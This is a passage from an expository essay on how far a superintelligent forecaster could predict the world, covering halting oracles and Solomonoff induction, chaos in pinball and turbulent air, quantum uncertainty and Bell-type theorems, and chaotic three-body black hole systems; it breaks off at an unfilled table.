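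Undecidability also matters only if the forecaster knows the starting state exactly. Someone who has measured 30 digits of Moore's tape will usually run out of digits long before it matters whether the machine ever stops. Digital computers are the clearest case where a forecaster can meet this condition. Programmers can know a program's starting state exactly, and error correction keeps out most noise, so a halting oracle could predict things about software that no ordinary computer can.

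### The ideal learner

Forecasters also use computation to learn from evidence, and here an oracle would have a more general use. Solomonoff induction, which Ray Solomonoff proposed in 1964, treats every program as a possible explanation of the data and gives more weight to shorter ones. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking*, define it by imagining a universal computer, which can run any program, with coin flips for its input. The weight M(*x*) is the probability that the output begins with the string *x*:

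M(*x*) = the sum of 2<sup>−length(*p*)</sup> over all programs *p* whose output begins with *x*.

Suppose the data so far, *x*, are 0101010101. Suppose also that a 20-bit program prints 01 forever, and that the shortest program that prints these ten digits followed only by 1s is 30 bits long. The first program gets 2<sup>10</sup>, or 1,024, times the weight of the second. The learner calculates the probability that the next digit is 1 by dividing M(*x*1), the total weight of programs whose output begins with *x* followed by 1, by M(*x*0) + M(*x*1).

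No program can calculate these weights exactly. If one could, a second program could use it to print a sequence in which every digit was the one the first program had given the lower probability. Solomonoff induction should learn any sequence that a program can print, but it would keep predicting this one wrongly, which is a contradiction.

An ordinary computer can still approach the right answer by running all programs in parallel and adding a program's weight to a running total whenever that program finishes printing *x*. The total rises towards M(*x*), but nobody can tell how close it is, because a program that has printed nothing for a year might still print *x* tomorrow.

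A forecaster with a halting oracle could estimate M(*x*) by repeatedly halving the range in which it could lie. The forecaster writes a program that adds up the weights and stops if the total ever exceeds one half, then asks the oracle whether the program will stop. The answer shows whether M(*x*) is above one half. A similar question about one quarter or three quarters halves the range again, and 20 questions locate M(*x*) to within about a millionth. Repeating this for each continuation gives a prediction as accurate as the forecaster likes.

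### How many mistakes the ideal learner makes

Hutter, in *New Error Bounds for Solomonoff Prediction*, compares Solomonoff induction with an informed forecaster who already knows the true probabilities. The main quantity is *K*, the length in binary digits of the shortest program that calculates those probabilities. Solomonoff had proved that the squared gaps between his method's probabilities and the true ones, added up over an endless sequence, have an expected total of no more than about

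½ × ln 2 × *K*, or roughly 0.35*K*.

This limits the ideal learner's total excess Brier score. If an event has a true probability *q* and a forecaster gives it a probability *p*, the expected Brier score is *q*(1 − *q*) + (*p* − *q*)². The first term is unavoidable, and the second is the excess. For a process that takes 1,000 binary digits to describe, the ideal learner's total excess would be at most about 350, even over a trillion predictions. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) notes that choosing a different universal computer changes the bound only by a constant. A bad choice could make that constant large. The bound also requires the true probabilities to be computable.

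The method does best when the data look random but follow an exact rule. Hutter's bounds imply that it would then make at most about 1.4*K* wrong guesses in total. If a 1,000-digit program generated a stream of seemingly random digits, it would make at most about 1,400 wrong guesses and predict every later digit correctly. If Wolfram is right that some apparent randomness is really computation, an oracle could uncover it this way, as long as fresh noise did not keep entering the system.

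A biased coin leaves much less to learn. Suppose it lands heads 70% of the time and each toss is independent of the others. The share of heads will usually be within 9 percentage points of 70% after 100 tosses, and within 1 point after 10,000. The ideal learner soon knows the bias almost exactly, and its best strategy is to guess heads every time. It will still be wrong on about 30% of tosses, however long it watches, because the earlier tosses contain no information about the next one beyond the bias.

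The same limit applies to the learner's Brier score. A forecaster who knows the coin's bias exactly has an expected score of 0.21 per toss. If describing the coin takes 100 digits, the learner's excess over that score, summed over all tosses, is at most about 35. Its average score would then be no worse than about 0.2135 over 10,000 tosses and almost exactly 0.21 over a million.

Hutter gives an example that combines a hidden rule with chance. A dealer has two dice, one with four black faces and two white, the other with two black and four white. A fixed rule determines which die the dealer throws. Players pay $3 a round and get back $5 if they guess the colour correctly. If the dealer uses both dice equally often, players who do not know the rule will be right about half the time and lose money. A player who knows the rule can be right two thirds of the time and make about 33 cents a round.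 Hutter calculates that a player using Solomonoff induction would start to profit after a few thousand rounds if the rule were not too complicated. That player would learn to predict which die the dealer throws, but never how it lands.

### What an oracle adds to planning

An ideal planner faces harder problems than an ideal predictor because it must compare the consequences of many possible actions. AIXI is an idealised agent that uses Solomonoff induction to predict what would follow from each action, then chooses the one with the highest expected reward. *On the Computability of AIXI* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) showed that an ordinary computer cannot converge on AIXI's exact choices through successive estimates, as it can on Solomonoff's weights. One difficulty is that when two plans are equally good, ever closer estimates of their value may never prove that they are equal.

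The problem becomes easier if the agent accepts a plan within some chosen small margin of the best. Leike and Hutter showed that an ordinary computer can approach such a plan, so a halting oracle would be enough to compute it. But even exact planning does not guarantee that the agent learns what it needs to know. Leike and Hutter note that AIXI may explore too little to correct the biases it started with. If it never tries an action, it may never learn what that action does, however well it reasons from what it has observed.

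For forecasters in general, a halting oracle would make a large difference to some parts of the problem and none to others:

- Exact simulation: gained. Any finite calculation can be rewritten as a question about whether a program stops, so the oracle could replace a simulation that would take an ordinary computer billions of years.
- Optimal inference: gained, to any accuracy. The forecaster could extract nearly everything that the available records reveal about the future, including rules too complicated for people to find.
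- Optimal planning: gained, to within a small margin, although the plan would be the best one only for what the agent knew at the time.
- Missing data: not gained. As with the unread digits of the doubling map, the oracle could not tell which of the possible starting states was the real one.
- Chance: not gained. The oracle could help the forecaster find the right probabilities, and the outcomes would still vary as those probabilities imply.

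## Chaos and the precision of measurement

A halting oracle would not improve a forecaster's instruments. In *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, Heninger and Johnson point out that every forecast contains small errors, because instruments read a finite number of digits, simulations round their numbers, outside forces disturb the system, and molecules move at random. A forecaster can reduce some of these errors, but chaos makes the rest grow exponentially, so Heninger and Johnson expect only "logarithmic returns" from better measurement. On this view, measurement limits prediction long before computing power does.

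### How much time a better instrument buys

Suppose a forecaster measures a chaotic system with an initial error δ, and the forecast stays useful until the error reaches a tolerated size Δ. If the system's Lyapunov exponent is λ, then after a time *t* the error is about

δ × e<sup>λ*t*</sup>.

The forecast fails at the time *T* when this equals Δ. Dividing both sides by δ and taking natural logarithms gives λ*T* = ln(Δ/δ), so the predictability horizon is

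*T* = (1/λ) ln(Δ/δ).

The system determines λ, and the purpose of the forecast determines Δ. Better instruments can reduce δ, but δ appears only inside the logarithm, so an instrument *k* times as precise lengthens the horizon by (1/λ) ln *k*, regardless of the old one's precision.

For the doubling map, the Lyapunov exponent λ is ln 2 per step, meaning that small errors double each step, so predicting ten more steps requires an instrument about a thousand times more precise.

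Precision is much easier to increase in a computer than in a measurement. Rounding errors in a simulation grow as measurement errors do, so a longer forecast also requires more digits in the computer. But ten more steps of the doubling map require only ten more binary digits, which any computer can supply. For a chaotic system with few variables, a modest computer could use far more precise measurements than anyone could make.

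### Twelve bounces of a pinball

Jeffrey Heninger's example for AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI, is a pinball that bounces between three round disks on a flat, frictionless table. Each disk has a radius *R* of 2 centimetres, and the gap *L* between any two disks is 5 centimetres. The player wants to keep the ball between the disks for as long as possible.

Suppose the ball's path misses the centre of a disk by a distance *b*, and the ball hits the disk at an angle θ from the line through the centre. Then *b* = *R* sin θ. If the player's aim is off by a small distance d*b*, the ball hits at a slightly different angle, and the difference is dθ = d*b* / (*R* cos θ). Because the ball bounces off at the same angle at which it arrives, its new direction is off by twice this, 2dθ. By the time it has crossed the gap to the next disk, it is off course by at least

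2*L* dθ = (2*L* / *R* cos θ) d*b*.

Since cos θ is never more than 1, the error grows by a factor of at least 2*L*/*R*, which is 5, at each bounce. An error the width of an atom, 10<sup>−10</sup> metres, grows to at least 2.4 centimetres after 12 bounces, since 5<sup>12</sup> is about 244 million. By then a ball aimed at the centre of a disk could miss it.

Each thousandfold improvement in aim adds about four predictable bounces, because ln 1,000 / ln 5 is about 4.3. If the initial error is a tenth of a millimetre, the error exceeds the disk's radius on the fourth bounce. If the initial error is a thousand times smaller, this happens on the eighth bounce, and if it is the size of an atom, on the twelfth. Another thousandfold improvement would add about four more bounces, but Heninger notes that quantum mechanics rules out that precision.

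The calculation favours the player by assuming perfect disks, an exactly known speed and the smallest possible error growth at each bounce. The geometry is simple enough to do with a straightedge and compass, so neither faster computation nor deeper understanding would help. Heninger allows that a superintelligence might build better cameras and launchers and outdo people after eight bounces, but it would soon meet the same limit. Skilled players do well at real pinball mainly by keeping the ball away from the parts of the table where it moves chaotically.

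### Lorenz's finite horizon

In this idealised pinball, only the size of atoms stops a player from gaining more bounces with better aim. The meteorologist Edward Lorenz, who introduced the butterfly effect, proposed in 1969 that some fluids have a stricter limit. *Butterfly Effects in Turbulence* (Valadão, Aurell and colleagues, 2026) quotes his claim that two nearly identical states of such a fluid would differ as much as two random ones within a finite time, which "cannot be lengthened by reducing the amplitude of the initial error". This contradicts the horizon formula, in which a small enough δ makes *T* as long as the forecaster likes.

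Turbulent fluids contain eddies, or swirls, of many sizes. Large eddies pass their energy to smaller ones, and viscosity turns the motion of the smallest into heat. An eddy's turnover time is its size divided by its typical speed, roughly how long it takes to go round once. According to the mathematician Andrei Kolmogorov's theory of turbulence, an eddy of size ℓ has a typical speed of about (εℓ)<sup>1/3</sup>, where ε is the rate at which each kilogram of fluid passes energy down to smaller eddies. The turnover time is then about

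ℓ / (εℓ)<sup>1/3</sup> = ε<sup>−1/3</sup> ℓ<sup>2/3</sup>.

Halving an eddy's size multiplies its turnover time by 2<sup>−2/3</sup>, or about 0.63, so small eddies change much faster than large ones.

An error in the small eddies soon disturbs the ones twice as large, which disturb the next size up, and so on. Valadão and colleagues describe a simple estimate by the meteorologist Douglas Lilly, in which the error takes about one turnover time to spoil the forecast at each new size. If the largest eddies have a turnover time *T*<sub>0</sub>, an error that starts in infinitely small eddies reaches them after

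*T*<sub>0</sub> × (1 + 0.63 + 0.40 + 0.25 + …) = *T*<sub>0</sub> / (1 − 0.63) ≈ 2.7 *T*<sub>0</sub>.

The sum has infinitely many terms but a finite total, because each term is 0.63 times the one before. The table below applies the sum to air near the ground, using the value of ε from *Spontaneous stochasticity amplifies even thermal noise to the largest scales of turbulence* (Bandak, Mailybaev and colleagues, 2024). With that value, eddies 1 kilometre across turn over in about 4.9 minutes.

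| Largest eddies missing from the data | Time until 1 km eddies are unpredictable |
|---|---|
| 500 m | 4.9 minutes |
| 250 m | 7.9 minutes |
| 125 m | 9.9 minutes |
| 63 m | 11.1 minutes |
| 8 m | 12.7 minutes |
| 1 m | 13.0 minutes |
| Infinitely small | 13.2 minutes |

Measuring the 500-metre eddies extends the forecast by three minutes. Once a forecaster has measured everything down to 2 metres, measuring all the smaller eddies adds only about 8 seconds. The exact times depend on rough assumptions, but the forecast has a finite limit whenever turnover times shrink by a constant factor from each eddy size to the next smaller one. The climate physicist Tim Palmer and colleagues later called this limit the "real butterfly effect", to distinguish it from the ordinary chaos usually called the butterfly effect.

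### Spontaneous stochasticity

Two specks of dust drifting in turbulent air show how a finite horizon can arise from a vanishingly small error. The further apart they are, the larger the eddies that separate them. In Kolmogorov's theory, the distance *r* between them grows at a rate proportional to its own cube root, which in suitable units is

d*r*/d*t* = *r*<sup>1/3</sup>.

Specks that start a thousandth of a unit apart take 1.485 units of time to be one unit apart, and specks that start a millionth apart take 1.49985. However close they start, they never take longer than 1.5. Under ordinary chaos, where d*r*/d*t* = *r*, the first pair would take 6.9 units of time and the second 13.8, and there would be no upper limit on the time as the starting distance shrank.

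If both specks start at exactly the same point, the turbulent equation has more than one solution. The specks could stay together forever, with *r* = 0, or separate at once, with *r* = (2*t*/3)<sup>3/2</sup>. Even someone who knew the law and the starting point perfectly could not predict which would happen. In practice some tiny random push will separate the specks, and their later separation hardly depends on the strength of the push.

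Physicists call this spontaneous stochasticity. The large-scale motion stays random even as the noise that triggers it becomes vanishingly small. With ordinary chaos, repeated runs to a fixed date would converge on a single outcome as the noise shrank to zero, but here they would still differ. Spontaneous stochasticity can affect the motion of the whole fluid as well as specks in it. Mathematicians have proved that the Euler equations, which describe an ideal fluid without viscosity, have infinitely many solutions for some rough starting flows.

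All real fluids have viscosity, but it has little effect on large, fast flows. The effect shrinks as the Reynolds number, which is speed times size divided by viscosity, grows. In the air near the ground, the Reynolds number is about 230 million. Spontaneous stochasticity strictly occurs only in the limit of an infinite Reynolds number, so its practical importance for real fluids depends on whether a very large Reynolds number has nearly the same effect.

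### Thermal noise in a simplified atmosphere

Molecules in any fluid move at random, but this thermal noise is far too weak to notice in a gust of wind. *Beyond chaos*, a 2025 review of turbulence, notes that spontaneous stochasticity needs a minimum level of noise and that thermal noise was not obviously enough. Bandak and colleagues tested whether it was, using thermal noise as the only disturbance.

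They used a shell model because the best simulations of the full fluid equations reach Reynolds numbers of only about 500. The model represents the sizes of eddies but not their positions. Each shell stands for eddies half the size of those in the shell before, and one complex number describes their motion. Neighbouring shells exchange energy by a rule that imitates the fluid equations. Viscosity removes energy from the smallest shells, and a tiny random term represents thermal noise.

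Bandak and colleagues ran the model many times from an identical starting state and changed only the noise, so any differences between runs came from the noise. The smallest eddies soon differed from run to run, and the differences spread in a wave to larger and larger eddies. For eddies about 4 millimetres across, the differences were 10,000 to 100,000 times larger than thermal noise could have caused directly. As the Reynolds number rose nearly a hundredfold, the spread of outcomes settled into a fixed pattern, and two different kinds of noise produced the same pattern.

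They defined the randomisation time as the time until the variation between runs is as large as the average energy of eddies of that size. For eddies larger than about 10 centimetres, it is

*t* = 3.4 ε<sup>−1/3</sup> ℓ<sup>2/3</sup>.

With their value for air near the ground, ε = 0.04 m²/s³, the formula gives about 2 seconds for eddies 10 centimetres across and 17 minutes for eddies 1 kilometre across. The second figure is close to Lilly's estimate of 13 minutes. The strength of the noise does not appear in the formula. Bandak and colleagues estimate that noise would be too weak to have this effect only if its relative strength fell below about e<sup>−√Re</sup>, where Re is the Reynolds number. For air near the ground, that threshold has more than 6,000 zeros after the decimal point, while their figure for thermal noise has 38.

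These results come from a model with no spatial structure, and Bandak and colleagues say it is an open question whether real fluids behave the same way. According to *Spontaneous stochasticity in the fluctuating Navier-Stokes equations on a logarithmic lattice* (2025), nobody had yet looked for the effect in the full three-dimensional equations, even in simulations. That study used an intermediate model that keeps the form of the three-dimensional equations but includes far fewer wavelengths, each shorter than the last by a constant factor.

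Two studies from 2026 make it less likely that the effect is a quirk of one set of simulations. In one, *On the importance of stochasticity in closures of turbulence*, Freitas, Biferale and colleagues ran a shell model of turbulence 1,024 times from each of 256 starting states. Uncertainty again spread from the smallest eddies to the largest within one turnover time of the largest, and a single microscopic disturbance at the start soon had the same effect as continual noise. When they left out the smallest eddies, as practical simulations must, and disturbed only the starting state, uncertainty grew much too slowly, which would make a forecaster overconfident. Adding random disturbances throughout the run largely corrected the growth rate.

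The designers of shell models choose how the shells interact, and those choices might be responsible for the effect. *Designing turbulence through hierarchies* (Tuteri and Freitas, 2026) avoids this problem by simulating a chain of rigid pendulums that follows Newton's laws. Each link is half as long as the one before and carries half the mass. In the simulation, thermal noise spread from the smallest link to the largest within a fraction of the time the largest took to complete one cycle. An experimenter could test this prediction by building such a chain or an electrical version of it. Success would show only that a real physical system can behave this way, and air might still behave differently.

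### Where each kind of error growth applies

Ordinary chaos and Lorenz's finite horizon can both occur in the same fluid, at different sizes of error. Valadão and colleagues combine them by letting the error's growth rate depend on its size. The table applies their formulas to air near the ground, using the atmospheric values from Bandak and colleagues. The error is the difference between the forecast and true wind speeds.

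| Error in wind speed | How the error grows | What better measurement buys |
|---|---|---|
| Below about 0.005 mm/s | Thermal noise soon swamps it | Almost nothing |
| 0.005 mm/s to 3 cm/s | Exponentially, by a factor of 2.7 about every 0.02 seconds | About 0.13 seconds for a thousandfold improvement |
| 3 cm/s to 3.4 m/s | At a rate of about ε/δ², which falls as the error δ grows | Less and less, up to a fixed limit |
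| About 3.4 m/s | It stops growing, because it is as large as the wind's own variation | Nothing, unless the error falls well below this |

The horizon formula holds in the second row, but it is of little use there. The smallest eddies are about half a millimetre across and turn over in about 0.02 seconds, so λ is enormous. For the larger errors in the third row, the time for an error to grow from δ to Δ is roughly

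*T* ≈ (Δ² − δ²) / ε.

Suppose a forecaster can tolerate an error of 1 metre per second. The forecast lasts about 19 seconds if the initial error is 0.5 metres per second, and almost 25 seconds if it is 0.1. Under this formula, reducing the initial error further can't extend the forecast beyond about 25 seconds. Thermal noise grows to 3 centimetres per second in only about a fifth of a second, so someone who knew the initial motion of the air in every detail could forecast only about a fifth of a second further than someone whose initial error was 3 centimetres per second.

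The pinball's error grows by about the same factor at each bounce until it is as large as the disks, because the pinball has no such hierarchy of smaller and faster motions. The horizon formula therefore holds almost until the error reaches that size, and improving the aim by a given factor always adds about the same number of predictable bounces.

Valadão and colleagues also found that, in their shell model, viscosity at first weakened a disturbance much smaller than the smallest eddies, sometimes by several orders of magnitude, before chaos made it grow. If the disturbance became as weak as the thermal noise, nobody could distinguish its effects from those of the noise. A very slight disturbance of the air might therefore leave no identifiable trace, but the forecast would still fail because the noise itself would grow.

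Larger weather systems change far more slowly than these eddies, and forecasts of them last for days.

### What the 2026 blow-up proofs mean for real fluids

In 2026, mathematicians using AI proved that the standard equations of fluid flow can blow up, meaning that the speed somewhere in the fluid becomes infinite in a finite time. According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026), 10,000 AI agents at OpenAI found a blow-up in the Navier–Stokes equations, which, unlike the Euler equations, include viscosity. Lei and Ren (2026) gave a simpler proof in *A Simplified Proof of Finite-time Blowup of Navier-Stokes with Smooth Forcing*. The fluid starts at rest, and a smooth force acts on a limited region of it. The speed becomes infinite at a single point, although the total kinetic energy stays bounded.

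Later proofs did not need the force. Tao (2026), in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, describes a proof for the Euler equations by Levent Alpöge, Tristan Buckmaster and Matei Coiculescu, and a proof for the Navier–Stokes equations by Alpöge and Buckmaster. Both relied heavily on AI and have versions in the proof-checking language Lean. For Navier–Stokes, the strategy was to compute an approximate flow that repeats its pattern at ever smaller scales, then prove that an exact solution exists close to it.

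Real fluids do not reach infinite speeds. The equations treat a fluid as continuous, so they stop being accurate at the scale of molecules. In *What does OpenAI’s fluid-dynamics breakthrough mean for real-world engineering?*, Adam Kovac quotes Florian Schaefer of New York University, who calls OpenAI's result an example "where the equations do not do what the physics would do". Kovac describes the result's scenario as too contrived to have much direct relevance to any real system. The unforced proofs remove the artificial force, but each shows only that some starting flow blows up, not that blow-up is common.

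Blow-up is also different from unpredictability. A flow could follow a single, fully determined path until its speed became infinite, and turbulent air can be unpredictable at ordinary speeds. The argument about thermal noise does not depend on a Navier–Stokes blow-up either. The equations that Bandak and colleagues started from leave out motion at the scale of molecules, so they have a single solution for each starting state and each pattern of noise.

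The Euler proof is more relevant, because spontaneous stochasticity depends on the Euler equations having more than one solution. Bandak and colleagues started their model from flows that were already rough at almost every scale, since a smooth flow would first have to develop a singularity. The proof shows that at least one smooth flow can develop one in finite time. It does not show that typical flows do, or that several different futures could follow. Forecasts of real turbulence hardly depend on whether smooth flows develop singularities, because turbulent air already has eddies of every size from a kilometre down to a millimetre.

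Averages over many eddies can remain predictable despite chaos, and computing power may limit those predictions more than measurement does. Justin Beroz, who runs an engineering company that specialises in turbulence, told Kovac that engineers still rely on experiments to measure lift and drag because they lack good simulation tools. A new aeroplane can take a decade and $30 billion to develop, and he says that roughly half of the time and cost goes on physical prototypes and wind-tunnel tests. A superintelligence that found better ways to calculate these averages could save much of that time and money without predicting the paths of individual eddies.

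## Quantum chance and the limits of knowable detail

Better instruments can extend how far ahead we can predict chaotic systems, though only slowly. But according to standard quantum mechanics, no instrument could make a perfect forecast possible, because some outcomes depend on nothing that anyone could have measured beforehand. The practical question is whether this quantum uncertainty grows large enough to affect events that people care about.

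### The uncertainty principle and the Born rule

According to the uncertainty principle, a particle cannot have both a precise position and a precise momentum (its mass times its velocity). If its position has a spread of Δ*x* and its momentum a spread of Δ*p*, then

Δ*x* × Δ*p* ≥ ħ/2,

where ħ, the reduced Planck constant, is about 10<sup>−34</sup> joule-seconds. Confining an electron to the width of an atom leaves its speed uncertain by at least 580 kilometres per second. For a billiard ball confined just as precisely, the minimum uncertainty is about 3 × 10<sup>−24</sup> metres per second.

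Quantum theory describes a system by a wave function, which gives each possible result of a measurement a number called an amplitude. Under the Born rule, the probability of a result is the square of the size of its amplitude. For example, a photon polarised at an angle θ to a filter has an amplitude of cos θ for passing through, so it passes with probability cos²θ, which is 75% at 30 degrees and 50% at 45 degrees. Of two photons polarised at 45 degrees, one may pass and the other may not, and nothing in the theory distinguishes them beforehand. Even the best possible forecaster could do no better on such photons than someone who always answers 50%.

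### What Bell's theorem excludes

Albert Einstein suspected that quantum theory was incomplete and that a deeper theory would explain the apparent chance. In 1964 John Bell proved that a large class of such theories cannot match the predictions of quantum mechanics. Del Santo and Gisin (2026) explain in *Quantum Foundations Beyond Bell's Theorem* that the proof needs two assumptions. Locality means that a measurement's result depends only on the local instrument's setting and what the particle carries from its source. Freedom of choice means that the settings experimenters choose are statistically independent of what the particles carry.

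Suppose a source sends one particle to Alice and another to Bob, who are far apart. Each chooses one of two settings, 0 or 1, and gets a result of +1 or −1. If Alice's particle carries a fixed answer for each setting, call the answers *a*<sub>0</sub> and *a*<sub>1</sub>, and call Bob's *b*<sub>0</sub> and *b*<sub>1</sub>. Now consider the combination

*S* = *a*<sub>0</sub>*b*<sub>0</sub> + *a*<sub>0</sub>*b*<sub>1</sub> + *a*<sub>1</sub>*b*<sub>0</sub> − *a*<sub>1</sub>*b*<sub>1</sub> = *a*<sub>0</sub>(*b*<sub>0</sub> + *b*<sub>1</sub>) + *a*<sub>1</sub>(*b*<sub>0</sub> − *b*<sub>1</sub>).

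Bob's two answers are either equal or opposite, so one bracket is 0 and the other is 2 or −2. *S* is therefore 2 or −2 for every pair of particles, and its average over many pairs cannot exceed 2. Letting the particles carry probabilities instead of fixed answers does not raise this limit.

Alice and Bob can each measure only one setting per pair, so they estimate the four averages from different pairs. For certain entangled particles, whose joint state is not just a combination of two separate states, quantum theory predicts an *S* of 2√2, or about 2.83. Experimenters have measured values above 2, including in tests that closed all the major loopholes, so at least one of Bell's assumptions must be false. A deterministic theory is still possible if it gives up locality or freedom of choice.

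### Whether any further information could improve the forecast

Bell's theorem leaves open whether some undiscovered fact could improve predictions of quantum results without making them certain. Colbeck and Renner (2010), in *No extension of quantum theory can have improved predictive power*, give the example of information that would let someone guess a 50–50 result correctly 75% of the time. They prove that no such information can exist if quantum theory is correct and experimenters can choose their measurement settings freely.

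In their proof, Alice and Bob each have *N* settings, arranged in a chain that alternates between Alice's and Bob's, with a small change in angle at each step. For suitable entangled particles, neighbouring settings almost always give equal results, while the first and last settings almost always give opposite results. Suppose the extra information shows that Alice's result at the first setting has a 75% chance of being +1. Bob's result at the next setting must then have nearly the same chance, and so on along the chain, so the chance at the last setting should also be near 75%. But the last result is almost always the opposite of the first, so that chance should be near 25%.

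Both can be true only if the results break the expected pattern often enough. Quantum theory predicts that the chances of a break, added up over the whole chain, come to 2*N* sin²(π/4*N*). The extra information can raise the success rate above 50% by at most half of this sum. The highest possible success rate is 79% with two settings each, 70% with three, which is too low for the 75% example, and 50.6% with 100. This limit approaches 50% as the number of settings grows. Because real equipment is imperfect, experiments can bring the limit close to 50% but never show that it is exactly 50%. Colbeck and Renner extend the proof to other quantum states by assuming that quantum theory also describes the measuring process.

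The argument also requires that Bob's choice of setting does not change Alice's odds, even when they are calculated with the extra information. Colbeck and Renner derive this from their free-choice assumption, which says that a choice may be correlated only with events that a signal from it could reach without exceeding the speed of light. Del Santo and Gisin report the objection that this assumption is stronger than Bell's theorem needs and excludes some theories that ordinary freedom of choice allows. Defenders reply that a free choice should affect only its own future, and that Bell described free choices in the same way.

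*Observability and Predictability in Quantum and Post-Quantum Physics* (2024) raises a different objection, which is that Colbeck and Renner never make clear what would count as an extension of quantum theory. It argues that a theory with a real predictive advantage would have to contradict quantum predictions in some circumstances. A superintelligence could therefore make better predictions than the Born rule only if quantum theory fails in circumstances physicists have not yet found.

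### Deterministic theories and the observer inside them

Bohmian mechanics is a deterministic theory in which particles always have definite positions and the wave function guides their motion. It reproduces the predictions of quantum mechanics by giving up locality, so the motion of one particle can depend on what happens to another far away. An outside observer who knew every position could predict every result. In *Quantum Equilibrium and the Origin of Absolute Uncertainty*, Dürr, Goldstein and Zanghí (1992) argue that nobody inside such a universe could do this.

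Suppose a particle's wave function is spread equally over two boxes, although the particle is really in only one. To know which one, a forecaster would need a record somewhere in the particle's surroundings, such as in an instrument, a notebook or a brain. Dürr and colleagues show that once the wave function is given, the particle's position is not correlated with anything in its surroundings, so no record can give better odds than the Born rule. Looking inside the boxes would reveal where the particle is, but it would also concentrate the wave function in one of them. A narrow wave function soon spreads out again, so knowing precisely where a particle is now leaves its later position uncertain.

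This result applies to typical starting arrangements of the universe and does not account for relativity. In an atypical Bohmian universe, people might learn more from records, but experimental results there should deviate from the Born rule, and real results have not. For typical universes, Dürr and colleagues conclude that no device "based on any present or future technology" could provide the missing knowledge.

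In the many-worlds interpretation, every possible result of a measurement occurs, each in its own branch of the world. A forecaster could in principle calculate all the branches and still not know which result they would see. *Probability and the Many-Worlds Interpretation of Quantum Theory* discusses this problem using Lev Vaidman's sleeping-pill example. An experimenter falls asleep before a quantum coin toss, and assistants carry her to one of two identical rooms, depending on the result. In each branch she wakes in a definite room without knowing which. Before the toss, there is no single future room for her or anyone else to predict.

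We can therefore infer little from determinism alone about how well anyone can predict. Gisin (2018), in *Indeterminism in Physics, Classical Chaos and Bohmian Mechanics*, points out that we can make any theory with chance in it deterministic by adding the results of all future measurements to the starting state and assuming that they stay hidden until the measurements happen.

Superdeterminism gives up freedom of choice instead of locality. On this view, events in the distant past shaped both the particles' hidden properties and the experimenters' choices of settings, so the properties are correlated with those choices and fix the measurement results in advance. A forecaster who could read the properties could predict results more accurately than the Born rule does, but nobody has found a way to read them. Colbeck and Renner note that a device that could guess experimenters' choices in advance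 would be evidence against their free-choice assumption.

### From quantum noise to billiards and coins

Quantum uncertainty matters for everyday forecasts only if something magnifies it, as chaos can. Albrecht and Phillips (2012), in *Origin of probabilities and their application to the multiverse*, estimate how many collisions this takes in a gas of freely moving balls. The uncertainty principle leaves a small uncertainty, Δ*b*, in how squarely two balls hit each other. If the balls have radius *r* and travel a distance *l* between collisions, each collision multiplies the uncertainty by about 1 + 2*l*/*r*. It becomes unclear which balls will collide next after about

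*n* = ln(*r*/Δ*b*) / ln(1 + 2*l*/*r*)

collisions.

| System | Radius | Starting uncertainty Δ*b* | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bumper cars | 1 m | 3.4 × 10<sup>−18</sup> m | 25 |
| Billiard balls | 2.9 cm | 5.1 × 10<sup>−17</sup> m | 8 |
| Water molecules | 3.0 × 10<sup>−10</sup> m | 1.3 × 10<sup>−10</sup> m | Fewer than 1 |
| Nitrogen molecules in air | 1.6 × 10<sup>−10</sup> m | 2.9 × 10<sup>−9</sup> m | Fewer than 1 |

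When billiard balls travel a metre between collisions, each collision magnifies an error about 70 times. At that rate, an instrument accurate to a thousandth of a millimetre would keep a forecast useful for two or three collisions, and a perfect instrument would add only five or six more. In air and water, quantum uncertainty dominates from the first collision, so Albrecht and Phillips argue that all the randomness in these fluids is quantum. If they are right, the thermal noise that disturbs turbulent air is also quantum, and no measurement could remove it.

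They apply the same idea to a coin toss. The timing of nerve signals varies by about a thousandth of a second, which they trace to the random motion of molecules in and around nerve cells. If the hand moves at 5 metres per second and gives the coin another 5, an error of this size in both the throw and the catch changes the flight time by about 0.7 thousandths of a second. A coin 1 centimetre across then makes about half a turn more or less, enough to make heads and tails equally likely.

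Albrecht and Phillips offer this only as a plausibility argument and say they have probably left out significant factors. Their figures imply that the coin turns more than 600 times a second, much faster than in an ordinary toss. At 40 turns a second, the same timing error would change the number of turns by only about 0.03. Even if quantum noise determines how the hand moves, an observer with a camera could still measure the coin after it leaves the hand and predict how it will land.

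Albrecht and Phillips make the much broader claim that every successful practical use of probability has a quantum origin. The physicist Sean Carroll suggested a counterexample, a bet on the millionth digit of π. The digit is fixed, yet someone who does not know it can reasonably treat all ten possibilities as equally likely. Albrecht and Phillips reply that the bet is fair only if the choice of which position in π to bet on is unrelated to the digit there, and that quantum noise in the chooser's brain or in a roulette wheel ensures this. *From the universe to subsystems* (2016) offers a rival explanation of chance without quantum mechanics. Even in a deterministic classical world, nearly all possible starting states would lead to about equal numbers of heads and tails over a long series of tosses.

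The π example also shows why a forecaster should care where a probability comes from. Anyone with a computer can calculate the millionth digit, so uncertainty about it is reducible even if a quantum process chose which digit to ask about.

### Three black holes and the Planck length

Three bodies that attract each other by gravity can also magnify tiny differences enormously. In *Gargantuan chaotic gravitational three-body systems and their irreversibility to the Planck length*, Boekholt, Portegies Zwart and Valtonen (2020) simulated 1,212 arrangements of three equal masses that start at rest. They ran each simulation until one body escaped, then reversed all the velocities and ran it for the same length of time. Newton's laws work equally well in reverse, so an accurate simulation should return to its starting point.

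At roughly the precision of ordinary computer arithmetic, about half the simulations failed to return. Greater precision helped very slowly. If ε is the error the simulation tolerates, the share that failed was about

1.4 × ε<sup>0.029</sup>.

Each tenfold improvement in precision therefore reduced the share by only about 6%. Boekholt and colleagues applied the formula to three black holes, each a million times as massive as the sun and about a parsec (3.3 light years) apart. A parsec is about 10<sup>51</sup> times the Planck length (about 10<sup>−35</sup> metres), the scale at which physicists expect gravity and quantum mechanics to interact strongly. Setting ε to 10<sup>−51</sup> gives a share of about 5%, and the team concluded that up to 5% of such triples are fundamentally unpredictable.

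Those triples had no overall rotation. In *Gargantuan chaotic gravitational three-body systems II*, Boekholt and Portegies Zwart (2023) found that rotation raised the share to about 30%, though they had expected it to reduce the chaos. They also compared the effect of the Planck length with the pull of a single sun-like star 1,000 parsecs away. The table gives the shares for the most chaotic group of triples at each scale.

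| Three bodies | Unpredictable because of the Planck length | Unpredictable because of one distant star |
|---|---|---|
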